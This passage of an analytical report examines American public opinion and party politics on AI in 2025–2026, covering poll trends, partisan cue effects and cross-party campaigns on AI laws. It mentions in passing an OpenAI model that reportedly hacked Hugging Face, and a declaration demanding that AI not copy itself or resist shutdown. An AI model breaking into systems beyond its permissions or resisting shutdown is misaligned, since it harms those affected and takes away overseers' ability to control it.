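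Favourability varies so much between pollsters that a trend is meaningful only if the same pollster has asked the same question each time. A second report in The Washington Times (2026) describes an NBC News poll from around the beginning of March in which 26% of voters viewed AI favourably and 46% negatively. *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026) reports that HarrisX found 56% favourable and 36% unfavourable in July. Opinion probably didn't improve that much between the two polls. NBC presumably made it easier to be neutral, since its figures leave 28% of voters with neither view and HarrisX's leave only 8%.

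### Whether Trump's posts changed Republican opinion

Navigator Research asked the same question about AI in three surveys. Republicans' net favourability towards AI, the percentage with a favourable view minus the percentage with an unfavourable one, fell from +17 in December 2025 to −1 in September 2026, then recovered to +15 in October, according to *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026). The recovery could reflect Trump's influence, because he told his supporters between the last two surveys that the alarm about AI was a hoax.

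The posts could be a natural experiment, in which an event affects one group more than another without a researcher arranging it. The test is whether Republicans changed after the posts in a way that other people did not.

Navigator's September survey gives a rough measurement of opinion before Trump's posts, though it was taken during a scare. Navigator's October interviews ran from 1 to 5 October, and the results file is dated the last day. The September file is dated 14 September, so those interviews probably ended on the day Trump published his posts. If they took five days, like the interviews in October and December, they began on 10 September, two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

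Navigator's reports don't give a score for non-Republicans, but it can be calculated, because the score for the whole sample is an average of Republicans and everyone else, weighted by their numbers. If Republicans are 40% of the sample, everyone else's score in October was (1 − 0.4 × 15) ÷ 0.6, or about −8. The bottom row of the table repeats the calculation for each survey.

| Net favourability of AI | 4–8 December 2025 | September 2026 | 1–5 October 2026 |
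|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | +17 | −1 | +15 |
| Whole sample | +8 | −9 | +1 |
| Everyone else (estimated) | +2 | −14 | −8 |

The figures for Republicans and for everyone else fell by similar amounts between December and September. Both then rose, by 16 points among Republicans and about 6 among everyone else. The estimates for everyone else assume that Republicans make up 40% of respondents. Republicans were 34% (339 of 1,007) of the AI Policy Institute's June sample of likely voters, and counting independents who lean Republican could raise that share to perhaps 45%. Across that range, the rise among everyone else is between 5 and 7 points.

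Opinions of AI improved even among people who had no wish to follow Trump, most likely because the scare faded. They improved by about 10 points more among Republicans, and Trump's posts could plausibly explain that difference.

The extra rise could also be chance. Navigator Research (2025) interviewed 1,000 registered voters in December. If the later surveys were the same size, the 16-point change among Republicans has a margin of error of about 13 points. The margin on the extra 10 points is about 17 points, because it combines the uncertainty in both groups, so the true figure could easily be zero. Another reason for caution is that net favourability among men aged 55 and over rose by 22 points in the same month, more than among Republicans, though many of these men are not Republicans.

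Even if the extra rise is real, it can't all be attributed to the posts of 14 September. Stan reports that on 19 September Trump again called the campaign against AI a hoax and promised an "AI Force" modelled on the Space Force. Before the October survey, he also held a summit with technology executives, where he argued that AI companies should regulate themselves. Conservative websites and industry-linked accounts were attacking AI safety advocates throughout. Trump may also have influenced opinion before the baseline survey, since he had already mocked critics of data centres in August.

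Everyone else is also a flawed comparison group, because Democrats heard about the posts too. Some probably reacted against them and became more hostile to AI. If so, the comparison would exaggerate how much Trump changed Republicans' views. A better design would interview the same people before and after the posts, or show a party leader's message to people chosen at random.

*Trump and AI* gives a different picture of the same week, based on a poll that an unnamed pollster conducted on 15 and 16 September, just after Trump's posts. Republicans approved of his performance as president by 77% to 23%, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy, while 18% disapproved and 42% were not sure. Although 73% of Republicans put safety first, only 28% thought Trump did. Republicans may have been slow to learn his position, or unwilling to adopt it. The series had no earlier poll, so the share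 who put safety first could have been higher before he posted.

The Navigator and *Trump and AI* results are compatible, because people can view AI favourably without thinking it safe, just as many people like cars and also support speed limits. If Trump did change Republicans' minds in September, the evidence suggests that he made some of them like AI more, but it doesn't show that he made them stop wanting rules.

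### Which party voters trust on AI

Neither party has become the clear choice of people worried about AI. The New York Times and Siena poll published on 15 September found that 42% of voters trusted Republicans more to handle AI and 40% trusted Democrats more, a difference within the margin of error. Rothschild (2026) notes in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* that AI was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans led. On AI, Republicans trailed by 32 points among voters under 30 and led by 15 among those aged 45 to 64.

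Fox News (2026) had found Democrats slightly ahead in April, by 51% to 46%, again within the margin of error. Navigator's October survey gave Democrats a clearer lead, 32% to 23%, but the largest group, 44%, trusted neither party or didn't know. On immigration, only 20% gave one of those answers. Polls that push people to pick a party make their preferences look firmer than they are.

Trump himself did worse in Navigator's October survey, where 52% of voters disapproved of his handling of AI and 33% approved. A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that most voters thought both his administration and Congress took the risks too lightly, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

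Many people had also missed the details of the September quarrel. Amodei had become one of Trump's main targets, yet 83% of Navigator's respondents were unfamiliar with him, which would make it difficult for a party cue aimed at him to influence them.

### Where extinction ranks among people's worries

The fear that divides politicians and commentators most sharply is a long way down the public's list. A survey by YouGov asked about the effects of technology in general:

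| Worry about technology | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| Misinformation | 84% |
| Personal privacy | 83% |
| Children's development | 79% |
| Government surveillance | 76% |
| The end of the human race | 41% |

Only 14% were very concerned about the end of the human race. Concern was 9 points higher among Democrats (46%) than among Republicans (37%). The 14% figure is consistent with the Seismic Foundation's research, in which job losses and damage to human relationships ranked above existential risk, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

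In Navigator's October survey, even after a month of headlines about AI killing everyone, the top worries were criminals and other bad actors using AI for things like cyberattacks (75%) and fake content flooding the internet (72%). Concern about jobs has also grown. Pew found that 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

Many people can be worried about a risk that ranks low. 61% of liberals told YouGov that they were concerned about AI ending humanity. But someone might be "concerned about the possibility" either because they think it likely or because extinction would be terrible however unlikely it is. People will also report more alarm when a poll asks them to rate fears one at a time than when it makes them choose between them.

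A July survey published by Puck (2026) asked voters to name the single biggest issue facing the country. Just 2% chose AI, and another 2% made it their second choice. Navigator, which lets people pick several priorities for the president and Congress, found that 16% included AI in September, up from 7% in December. That is still far below the 60% who picked inflation and the cost of living.

Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported in October that 64% of adults in an AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast. A parent worried about chatbots, a clerk worried about their job and a researcher worried about losing control of AI could all give that answer. Voters who want AI to slow down may therefore have little interest in the argument about superintelligence.

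## How the messenger changes whether people believe a warning

Most people can't check whether AI might escape human control, so what they believe depends partly on who is warning them. People often adopt the position of their own party's leaders, and may reject a position because the other party's leaders hold it. A speaker who has something to lose can also be unusually convincing. A warning attached to a divisive cause can split people who would otherwise have roughly agreed about the warning. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on taxes, climate change and disease, because researchers have barely tested these effects on warnings about AI.

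### Following one party and rejecting the other

Republicans' party loyalty and conservative principles usually lead them to support the same positions, so it is hard to tell which drives their opinions. Donald Trump's first term offered a way to separate the two, because he had made both conservative and liberal statements about policy. Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, used real examples of both kinds to test whether people would move towards whatever position Trump had taken.

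In Barber and Pope's study, many people accepted Trump's position on a policy, whether it was liberal or conservative. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, people who knew little about politics and people who called themselves conservatives were the most likely to do so. The last group is the most surprising, since a committed conservative ought to resist a liberal policy. Barber and Pope concluded that group loyalty shapes opinion more than ideological principles do. If the same is true of AI, Trump could probably move many Republicans towards regulation as well as away from it.

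*Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, which builds on Barber and Pope's design, found that when an issue mattered to people personally, they were less willing to follow Trump against their party's traditional position and more willing to follow him when he supported it. AI could fit either pattern. Opposing new regulation is the traditional Republican position, so a Republican who cares about AI might follow Trump more closely. But one who sees AI mainly as a danger to children might think he has taken the wrong side and follow him less closely.

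Party cues also seem to work best on issues that people can't easily place as liberal or conservative. A London School of Economics article (LSE, 2019) describes a study in which people considered alternatives on taxes, preschool funding and unemployment benefits. They tended to follow their party whichever side it took on the more ambiguous issues, but needed less guidance on clearer ones, such as unemployment benefits. AI regulation is probably ambiguous too, since people's position on a left-right scale made no significant difference to their views on it in the seven-country survey.

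Leaders of the other party can have the opposite effect. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that Republicans became more sceptical of climate science partly because they kept hearing Democrats champion it. The researchers combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism, annual from 1986 to 2014 and quarterly from 2001, and used software to measure the content of news coverage over the same years. Messages from party leaders, especially Democrats, were associated with changes in scepticism, including among Republicans.

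That association could have other causes. Democrats may talk more about the climate when they are proposing expensive laws, and Republicans may be reacting to the laws. Merkley and Stecula therefore ran an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They present it as further evidence that the cues were a cause. The Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank, similarly argues that mainstream conservative outlets were less uniformly hostile to climate science than most people suppose, but that Republicans heard the warnings overwhelmingly from politicians they already opposed.

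A warning about AI could lose Republican support even if no Republican attacked it. In September 2026, Republicans had two reasons to doubt such warnings. Trump was calling them a hoax, and Bernie Sanders, who caucuses with the Senate Democrats, was proposing to ban superintelligence.

### Speakers with something to lose

The best-known evidence that an unlikely speaker can persuade people comes from *Correcting misinformation about climate change* (Benegal and Scruggs, 2018). According to UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change*, 1,341 participants read a statement denying climate change, followed by a correction describing the broad scientific agreement that climate change is happening and that people are causing it. The researchers randomly attributed the correction to Republicans, Democrats or non-partisan climate scientists.

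Corrections from Republicans were the most effective, even more than those from scientists. This was true across party lines, though the size of the effect depended on the participant's party. The partisan gap also shrank after people read a correction.

In *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?* (2018), Benegal and Scruggs suggest that Republicans who defend climate science are persuasive because Republicans rarely do so and it may hurt them politically. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, lost his primary in 2010 after calling for action on climate change. Listeners have little reason to suspect such a person of taking that position to advance his career.

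Republican participants may simply have been following their own side. Democrats had no party loyalty to the speaker, so their response is better evidence that a statement is more persuasive when it is unexpected or could hurt the speaker.

Speakers can be persuasive for reasons other than the political risk they take by speaking. Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019), in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, gave 1,850 people an appeal about climate change that emphasised threats to either the environment or national security. They attributed it to Republican leaders, Democratic leaders, military officials or climate scientists. Attributing it to Republican or military leaders could make it more effective. Military leaders don't face Republican primary voters, so people may have trusted them for other reasons, such as their expertise in security or their distance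 from party politics.

It is less clear who counts as an unlikely speaker on AI. Jacob Coxon is a good candidate because he probably gave up valuable shares when he left Anthropic. Dario Amodei is a harder case. His call for slower development looks costly if you think regulation would hurt Anthropic's profits, but self-serving if you think it would hurt Anthropic's competitors more. Steve Bannon has attacked AI companies for so long that another attack from him would not be surprising. A warning from a Republican who had always supported Trump on technology would be more surprising, and disagreeing with Trump is riskier for that person now that Trump has called the fear a hoax.

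In the climate experiments, Benegal and Scruggs's speakers also had the advantage of reporting a scientific consensus. There is no comparable consensus that AI is likely to cause human extinction, so a politician who endorsed that warning would be asking people to trust a disputed forecast.

### A warning tied to a divisive cause

In the spring of 2016, Americans were learning about Zika, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause birth defects. Their views of it did not yet differ by ideology or religion, but some campaigners were already using it to argue about immigration or global warming. In *Culturally Antagonistic Memes and the Zika Virus*, Kahan, Jamieson and colleagues (2017) tested how such arguments might affect public opinion.

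In an experiment, 2,400 American adults each read one of three news stories about Zika, assigned at random. All three contained the same accurate health information, based on official advice. The first presented Zika only as a public health problem. The second opened with a warning from a group called Save our Planet that global warming could spread the virus. The third opened with a warning from a group called Protect America's Borders that immigrants could spread it.

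The researchers had also measured participants' general outlook. "Hierarchical individualists" are comfortable with differences in status and dislike government interference, while "egalitarian communitarians" want less inequality and more collective action. The table shows each group's average concern about Zika in standard deviations, where 0 is about the average for the whole sample.

| Version of the story | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians |
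|---|---|---|
| Public health only | −0.20 | 0.25 |
| Linked to global warming | −0.49 | 0.25 |
| Linked to immigration | 0.16 | −0.05 |

The link to global warming widened the gap between the groups from 0.45 to about 0.75 standard deviations. Hierarchical individualists became less worried and egalitarian communitarians did not change, so campaigners who made this argument would have reduced concern across the two groups. The link to immigration reversed the gap, leaving hierarchical individualists slightly more worried than egalitarian communitarians.

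Concern across the whole sample changed little, ranging from −0.10 to 0.07. These overall figures didn't show most of what happened, just as national totals didn't show how the parties' views of AI were changing.

Understanding science did not keep people from being swayed by stories that suited their group's outlook. Kahan and colleagues asked participants whether various false statements were true, including that Europe was having a Zika outbreak. People who scored modestly above average on science comprehension were 27 percentage points more likely to believe this statement if they had read the story in which fear of Zika suited their group's outlook. Among people with average scores, the differences were only 3 or 4 points and could have been due to chance. People who are good at evaluating evidence may also be good at finding reasons to agree with their own side.

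The stories had no detectable effect on support for policies such as developing a vaccine, but most participants already supported these policies strongly, which left little room to detect a change. The result is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants AI regulation, since people can disagree about a danger and still want similar measures against it. But it is far from proof that such stories don't reduce policy support.

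Kahan and colleagues changed the cause and the messenger together, so the experiment can't distinguish objections to Protect America's Borders from objections to the argument about immigration. Neither group in the experiment was promoting a conspiracy theory, so the results are only indirect evidence of what happens when someone like Mike Adams of Natural News repeats a researcher's warning about AI. An anti-immigration group repels one political side and attracts the other, whereas a conspiracy theorist might repel most people on both sides, which would reduce belief in the warning overall without dividing the public.

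Two vaccines illustrate the same process outside an experiment. Hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV) both spread through sex and can cause cancer. Parents usually learned about the hepatitis B vaccine from their child's doctor, and nearly every state required it with little controversy. The manufacturer of the HPV vaccine lobbied state legislatures to require it, hoping to establish itself before a competing product arrived. Parents then heard about the vaccine from political news, where some commentators called it the "slut shot", and in 2007 and 2008 bills to require it failed in dozens of states. Since the two diseases are so similar, Kahan and colleagues argue that the division depended on how people first heard about the vaccine and could have been avoided.

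### How much an endorsement should count

Suppose 200 out of 1,000 warnings about new technologies are true. Someone who knows nothing else about a particular warning should give it a 20% chance of being true. How much should that estimate change when a media outlet repeats the warning?

A careless outlet might repeat 80% of true warnings and 70% of false ones, while a selective outlet might repeat 30% of true warnings and 5% of false ones. The table also includes a third outlet that repeats 40% of true warnings and 80% of false ones, perhaps because the false ones are more exciting.

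| Outlet | True warnings repeated (of 200) | False warnings repeated (of 800) | Chance that a repeated warning is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 160 | 560 | 160 ÷ 720 = 22% |
| Selective | 60 | 40 | 60 ÷ 100 = 60% |
| Prefers false warnings | 80 | 640 | 80 ÷ 720 = 11% |

The careless outlet repeats far more true warnings than the selective one, but its reports are weak evidence because it repeats false warnings almost as readily. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the rates at which an outlet repeats true and false warnings. That ratio is 80 to 70, or about 1.1, for the careless outlet and 30 to 5, or 6, for the selective one. The listener starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the warning is true. Hearing it from the selective outlet multiplies those odds by 6, giving 6 to 4, or a 60% chance.

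More than three-quarters of the warnings that the careless outlet repeats are false, but its endorsement still raises the chance that a warning is true from 20% to 22%. A listener should more or less ignore the endorsement rather than count it against the warning. It would be evidence against the warning only if the outlet repeated false warnings at a higher rate than true ones. A long list of the outlet's errors can't establish this without a comparison with the true warnings it had the chance to repeat.

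By this reasoning, Natural News should have had almost no effect on anyone's view of AI, either when it warned of extermination in July 2026 or when it called the panic a psyop in September. Repetition by better outlets also counts for less than it seems to. If ten hosts discuss Coxon's posts without checking anything, they add no evidence beyond the posts themselves.

People have several reasons to react differently to a warning depending on who delivers it. They may never have heard the original warning. Someone who learns about superintelligence from an article on demonic possession is right to doubt the article, but may also come to doubt researchers who have never mentioned demons. A senator's adviser who has time to read only a few reports might reasonably skip a subject that seems popular with cranks, even though that popularity is little evidence of whether the warning is true.

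People also have a social reason to side with their group. Kahan and colleagues point out that one person's opinion has almost no effect on how dangerous a risk is to society, but can greatly affect what that person's friends think of them. A conservative who agrees with Sanders about AI won't noticeably change the chance of a catastrophe, but may have unpleasant arguments with friends. Siding with the group can therefore be rational for each individual, even when it leaves everybody worse informed.

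### What experiments on AI have tested

No published experiment seems to have shown people the same warning about AI and randomly attributed it to a Republican, a Democrat or a conspiracy theorist. The closest studies vary the warning's content, or vary its wording and speaker together.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four texts. Three were warnings, one each by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *WIRED* article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Russell wrote a leading AI textbook, while Aschenbrenner's text describes a vivid scenario set in the near future, so if one text persuaded the experts more than another, the cause could be the author's reputation, the argument or the writing.

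Surveys have a similar problem. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump voters in red states oppose AI accelerationism* reports that voters agreed more strongly with statements about AI by Pope Leo XIV and Senator Josh Hawley than with one by Marc Andreessen. But the three statements made different points, so voters may have been responding to the content rather than the speaker. The institute itself opposes the Republican leadership's attempts to block state AI laws.

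Other research tests wording. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, argues that talking directly about the most severe risks is unlikely to build a public movement. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes four focus groups held in July and August, made up of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. A dial test records participants' reactions moment by moment as they listen. One storyline worked with all four groups. It began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, turned to the OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face, and only then described future catastrophes.

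Focus groups are too small to measure public opinion, and these took place before Trump's posts in September. A storyline that conservatives liked in August may have become less appealing after the president called the danger a hoax.

Asking people whom they trust is a poor substitute for running an experiment. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a fifth of Americans said they trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, while others trusted sources including university researchers, international bodies, researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists. The climate experiment is a reason not to rely on such answers, because scientists changed fewer minds than Republicans did, though one might expect people to find scientists credible.

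The earlier experiment found that ChatGPT persuades people less once they have read that it favours the other party. This is indirect evidence that a speaker's political reputation affects how persuasive they are. The experiment tested arguments made by an AI, not warnings about AI, but its design could easily be adapted to test warnings.

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026), a trial registered in August 2026, tests a related idea. Its 600 to 800 participants first say what consequences they expect from AI. A random draw then decides whether each person thinks about an economic identity, a cultural one or no identity at all. Finally, they divide $100 among four organisations that address different effects of AI, and answer questions on policies concerning inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination. When the registration was last updated,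 in September, Wang planned to finish by 1 November and had posted no results.

The trial can show whether thinking about a group identity changes people's priorities, but not whether they believe a Republican more than a Democrat. It may also be too small to detect some important effects. Wang calculates that it could reliably detect a difference in how two identity groups respond only if the difference were at least about half a standard deviation. In the Zika experiment, linking the virus to global warming widened the gap between the groups by 0.3.

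### How far the comparison with climate change holds

Trump compared the fear of AI to "the Global Warming Scam", and the two cases have a lot in common. Experts warn about a danger that most people can't see, the remedies would restrict powerful industries, and a country that restrains itself may help a rival that doesn't. The climate case also shows that political leaders can create doubts about a scientific question. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives doubted global warming largely because of what prominent people said about it. Following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of scepticism among conservatives.

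Republicans' scepticism about climate science has grown since the 1990s, whereas Anderson and Bishop found the parties equally concerned about AI as recently as June 2025. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who ran a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, wrote in March 2026 that AI had still not become a strongly polarizing issue in advanced democracies. For *How new issues become polarized*, Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois, and describes early American policymaking on AI as apparently bipartisan. But the partisan gap among voters opened quickly in 2026, so campaigners on this newer issue may have less time than climate campaigners had.

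Climate policy often raises fuel or electricity prices now to prevent harm that will mostly happen later. By contrast, many people think AI itself will raise their bills or take their jobs, so restricting it can look like a way to save money. This makes it easier to win support for AI rules from people who dislike climate rules. The advantage could shrink if voters came to depend on AI at work, or if a slowdown damaged their retirement savings.

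The AI industry is openly divided over the dangers of its product, so Republicans can hear the warning from business leaders and not just from Democrats and academics. But the division also makes it easy to dismiss the warning as one company's attempt to hurt another, an accusation that climate scientists didn't face in the same form.

Both parties are divided as well. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) describes how Republican leaders twice failed to attach preemption of state AI laws to must-pass bills. Among Democrats, Ro Khanna rejects the pause on data centres that Sanders wants. These disagreements weaken party cues, because a loyal Republican who listens to both Trump and Hawley gets no single position to follow. Cues also seem weaker when the parties don't look far apart. If Hawley and Bannon gave up or stopped speaking out, the politics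 of AI would look much more like the politics of climate change.

Some conservatives may be hard for any politician to persuade. Tesler found that conservatives' views on evolution, unlike their views on the climate, were unrelated to how much political debate they heard. The belief that building superintelligence is blasphemous may be similarly unaffected by political debate, and Trump's assurance that "the robots will not be taking over" doesn't address it.

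## How cross-party alliances have affected legislation and elections

Both parties are divided over AI, and people who agree on little else have sometimes campaigned together on it. Four of these joint campaigns attracted national attention between July 2025 and May 2026. One sought to stop a law and succeeded. The other three called for new restrictions, which the federal government has not adopted.

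| Joint effort | Who joined | What they wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate vote, July 2025 | Democrats, Republican governors, attorneys general, child-safety groups, musicians, MAGA populists | Removal of a moratorium on state AI laws | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | AI researchers, religious leaders, public figures from left and right | A conditional ban on superintelligence | No ban |
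| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Faith groups, unions, progressive groups, conservative media figures | 33 principles on control, power, children, liberty and liability | No federal law |
| Letter to Trump, May 2026 | More than 60 of his allies | Government approval of powerful models before release | Trump weakened a planned review |

### The 99 to 1 vote

In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into President Trump's tax and spending bill. Congress had passed few AI rules, so companies would have faced few AI-specific rules at either the state or federal level. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues explain in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* that a state that regulated AI would have lost access to $500 million in federal funding for broadband and AI infrastructure. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July, hours before passing the rest of the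 bill.

Fewer senators disliked the moratorium than the lopsided vote suggests. Ted Cruz, its chief sponsor in the Senate, also voted to remove it, presumably because it was about to lose anyway. The amendment to remove it needed a simple majority, and Democrats and their allies held 47 seats, so four Republican votes were enough to pass it. The question is why a few Republican senators turned against a provision their own leaders wanted.

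State officials had the most obvious reason to object, since the moratorium would have taken away their power to write AI laws. Seventeen Republican governors opposed it publicly, as did attorneys general and state legislators from both parties. These officials gave Republican senators a conservative argument against it, that Washington should leave the states alone. Senators were also unlikely to offend many voters by opposing it. In an April 2025 poll by Eichen and colleagues, 54% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats wanted the government to regulate AI strictly.

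Concerns about children and musicians affected the outcome through one senator, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. She had long campaigned for children's safety online, and her state, the home of country music, had passed a law in 2024 to protect performers from AI imitations of their voices. In the last days before the vote, she negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws on child safety and performers' likenesses. Critics objected that the exemptions would not cover laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn soon abandoned the deal, saying it could let Big Tech continue to exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives", and proposed the amendment that removed the moratorium.

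Steve Bannon's campaign against "AI amnesty" peaked in the same few days, so nobody can cleanly separate its effect from that of the other groups. The compromise is a clue to who had bargaining power, because Cruz offered exemptions to children's advocates and musicians and gained nothing in return. Populist media probably didn't create the Republican opposition, since the governors and attorneys general had their own reasons for it. The strongest argument for Bannon's influence is that he made a partial moratorium harder for a conservative to defend. Without him, the full ten-year moratorium might still have failed, but a weaker one could have survived.

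### Three demands for action

The Future of Life Institute organised the second joint effort, a one-sentence statement published in October 2025. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. Modern Diplomacy's *Bannon, Tech Icons Join Call to Halt Superintelligent AI Development* lists Bannon and Glenn Beck alongside the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In its newsletter, the institute asked who would have predicted that Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, would sign the same letter.

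The statement's brevity helps explain its range of signatories. It named no agency to enforce the ban, no penalty and no test for deciding when the science was settled, so signatories could agree without discussing any of these. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) noted that Silicon Valley had ignored the institute's earlier appeal, a 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause in AI training.

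Almost a year later, a ban reached Congress in the bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar. Their ban would be permanent, whereas the statement left open a way to lift it. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) places the bill at the progressive end of the debate, even though Bannon and Beck had endorsed the earlier call for a ban.

The third, more ambitious effort was the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which is dated from a meeting in New Orleans on 26–28 January. Hardin (2026) announced it on 4 March in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, describing it as the work of faith groups, conservative media voices, unions, progressive organisations and AI experts.

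*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists 908 individual signatories and 313 organisations. Bannon, Bengio and Rice signed again, as did Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, which itself builds AI. The declaration repeats the October demand almost word for word and adds many others, some specific enough to put into law. Powerful systems would need an off switch, and companies could not design AI to copy itself or resist shutdown. Companies would also have to test chatbots before release for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts. Executives could face criminal penalties for catastrophic harm. Other principles, such as a request that AI development "prioritize solving real problems", would give a court very little to enforce.

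The institute also commissioned a poll to show that voters agreed. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) describes a survey on 19–20 February that asked 1,004 likely voters to choose between opposing statements. Eighty per cent chose keeping humans in charge, with strong oversight, and 10% chose fast, lightly regulated AI. As in other polls on AI safety, the first option was easy to choose. The finding that 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe is somewhat more informative, because that question was about a particular policy.

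The May letter was an alliance within Trump's movement rather than across parties, but many AI safety advocates and Democrats also want what it asked for. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the signatories included Bannon and the activists Amy Kremer and Brendan Steinhauser. They wanted the government to test potentially dangerous models and approve them before release, and compared the risks to those of nuclear systems and aviation. Humans First, the conservative group that had protested against data centres alongside liberals, organised the letter.

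The letter, unlike the October statement, was addressed to someone who could act on it and came from people with a claim on his loyalty. But Axios reported that even officials who supported testing had backed away from government approval. Trump then weakened a proposed 90-day review of advanced models after David Sacks and industry leaders objected. Bannon's large audience did not give him more influence over this decision than the investors and executives who could speak to the president directly.

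### State laws and the deadlock in Congress

In late 2025, Republican leaders again failed to attach preemption of state AI laws to a must-pass bill. In December, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court and revived the threat to withhold states' broadband money. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* observed that the order defied voters in both blue and red states, "from California to South Dakota". The order could make a state law expensive to defend, but only a court or Congress could override one.

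States continued to legislate. Later that month, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, which requires leading AI companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. But the companies had already won concessions. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, reported the week of Trump's order that Hochul was "gutting" the bill and trying to turn it into SB 53, California's milder law on the same subject. Her changes probably weakened New York's rules more than the order did.

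By the end of October 2026, New York was the only state to have passed a moratorium on data centres, according to *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026). Legislators had proposed bans in both Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning states. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, was among the loudest supporters of state regulation.

The main bipartisan bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It combines rules for the most advanced models with some preemption of state laws. This is a plausible bargain that would give companies a single set of rules and safety advocates a federal standard. But it is awkward for the 2025 alliance, because some members want safety standards while others mainly want to keep Congress from overriding state laws. In the Senate, John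 Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, pursued a narrower plan that would require companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them.

Neither plan had become law by September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Dario Amodei's essay put Congress under pressure to act. Basu considered consensus on federal regulation "almost unimaginable" that year and probably until early 2029. Democrats agreed that the matter was urgent but disagreed about what to do. Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a bipartisan committee with subpoena power, while Senator Chris Van Hollen demanded that OpenAI submit its models for federal review.

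The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said he would call the House back for a vote "if we had the solution", but he rejected an emergency moratorium. He suggested a summit between Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the main AI companies. Trump held a summit with technology executives that autumn and used it to argue that companies should regulate themselves. Sacks had already said that companies could slow down on their own if they thought AI was moving too fast.

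Some executives asked for a law because of competition between their companies, and self-regulation leaves that competition in place. The summit gave them no way to bind their rivals, and a law that did would need either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### When unlikely allies win

Research on lobbying suggests why the alliance succeeded in July 2025 and has struggled since. In *When Diversity Works*, Wiebke Marie Junk (2019) studied coalitions on 50 policy issues in five European countries. A coalition of very different groups shows politicians that its cause has broad support, but its members find it harder to cooperate. Junk found that diverse coalitions were more likely to succeed on prominent issues, and coalitions of similar groups on issues that attracted little attention.

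The moratorium began as a few paragraphs in an enormous budget bill, where a narrow group of companies had a good chance of getting its way. Once the provision became notorious, its opponents benefited from being such a broad group. Populist media may therefore have mattered even if Bannon didn't change any senator's mind, because telling a large audience about the provision could have drawn the public attention that helped his side.

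The comparison is loose because Junk studied European interest groups that lobbied together, whereas Bannon and the governors mostly campaigned in parallel. The study also measured an association, which may arise because diverse groups are drawn to prominent issues on which the public already agrees with them.

American evidence points in a similar direction for bills that a coalition supports. *Prioritized Interests* (Lorenz 2020) found that congressional committees were more likely to consider a bill if its supporters represented many different interests. It found no comparable association for the number of supporters or their campaign contributions. But committee consideration is an early step, and *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner et al. 2009), which followed 98 issues in Washington, found that existing policy usually survived.

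One reason is that a new law has to clear several hurdles, and opponents can stop it at any of them. A bill normally has to get through committee, pass the House, attract 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and avoid a veto. Opponents also don't have to object for the same reason. In July 2025, a governor defending state power, a singer worried about her voice and a podcaster who hated Big Tech could all support deleting the provision.

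Those allies would have to agree on each important clause to write a law. Suppose a bill has five contested clauses and the allies have an 80% chance of agreeing on each. If the clauses are independent, the chance that they agree on all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The real chance is higher because negotiators can trade one clause for another, but adding clauses still makes agreement harder.

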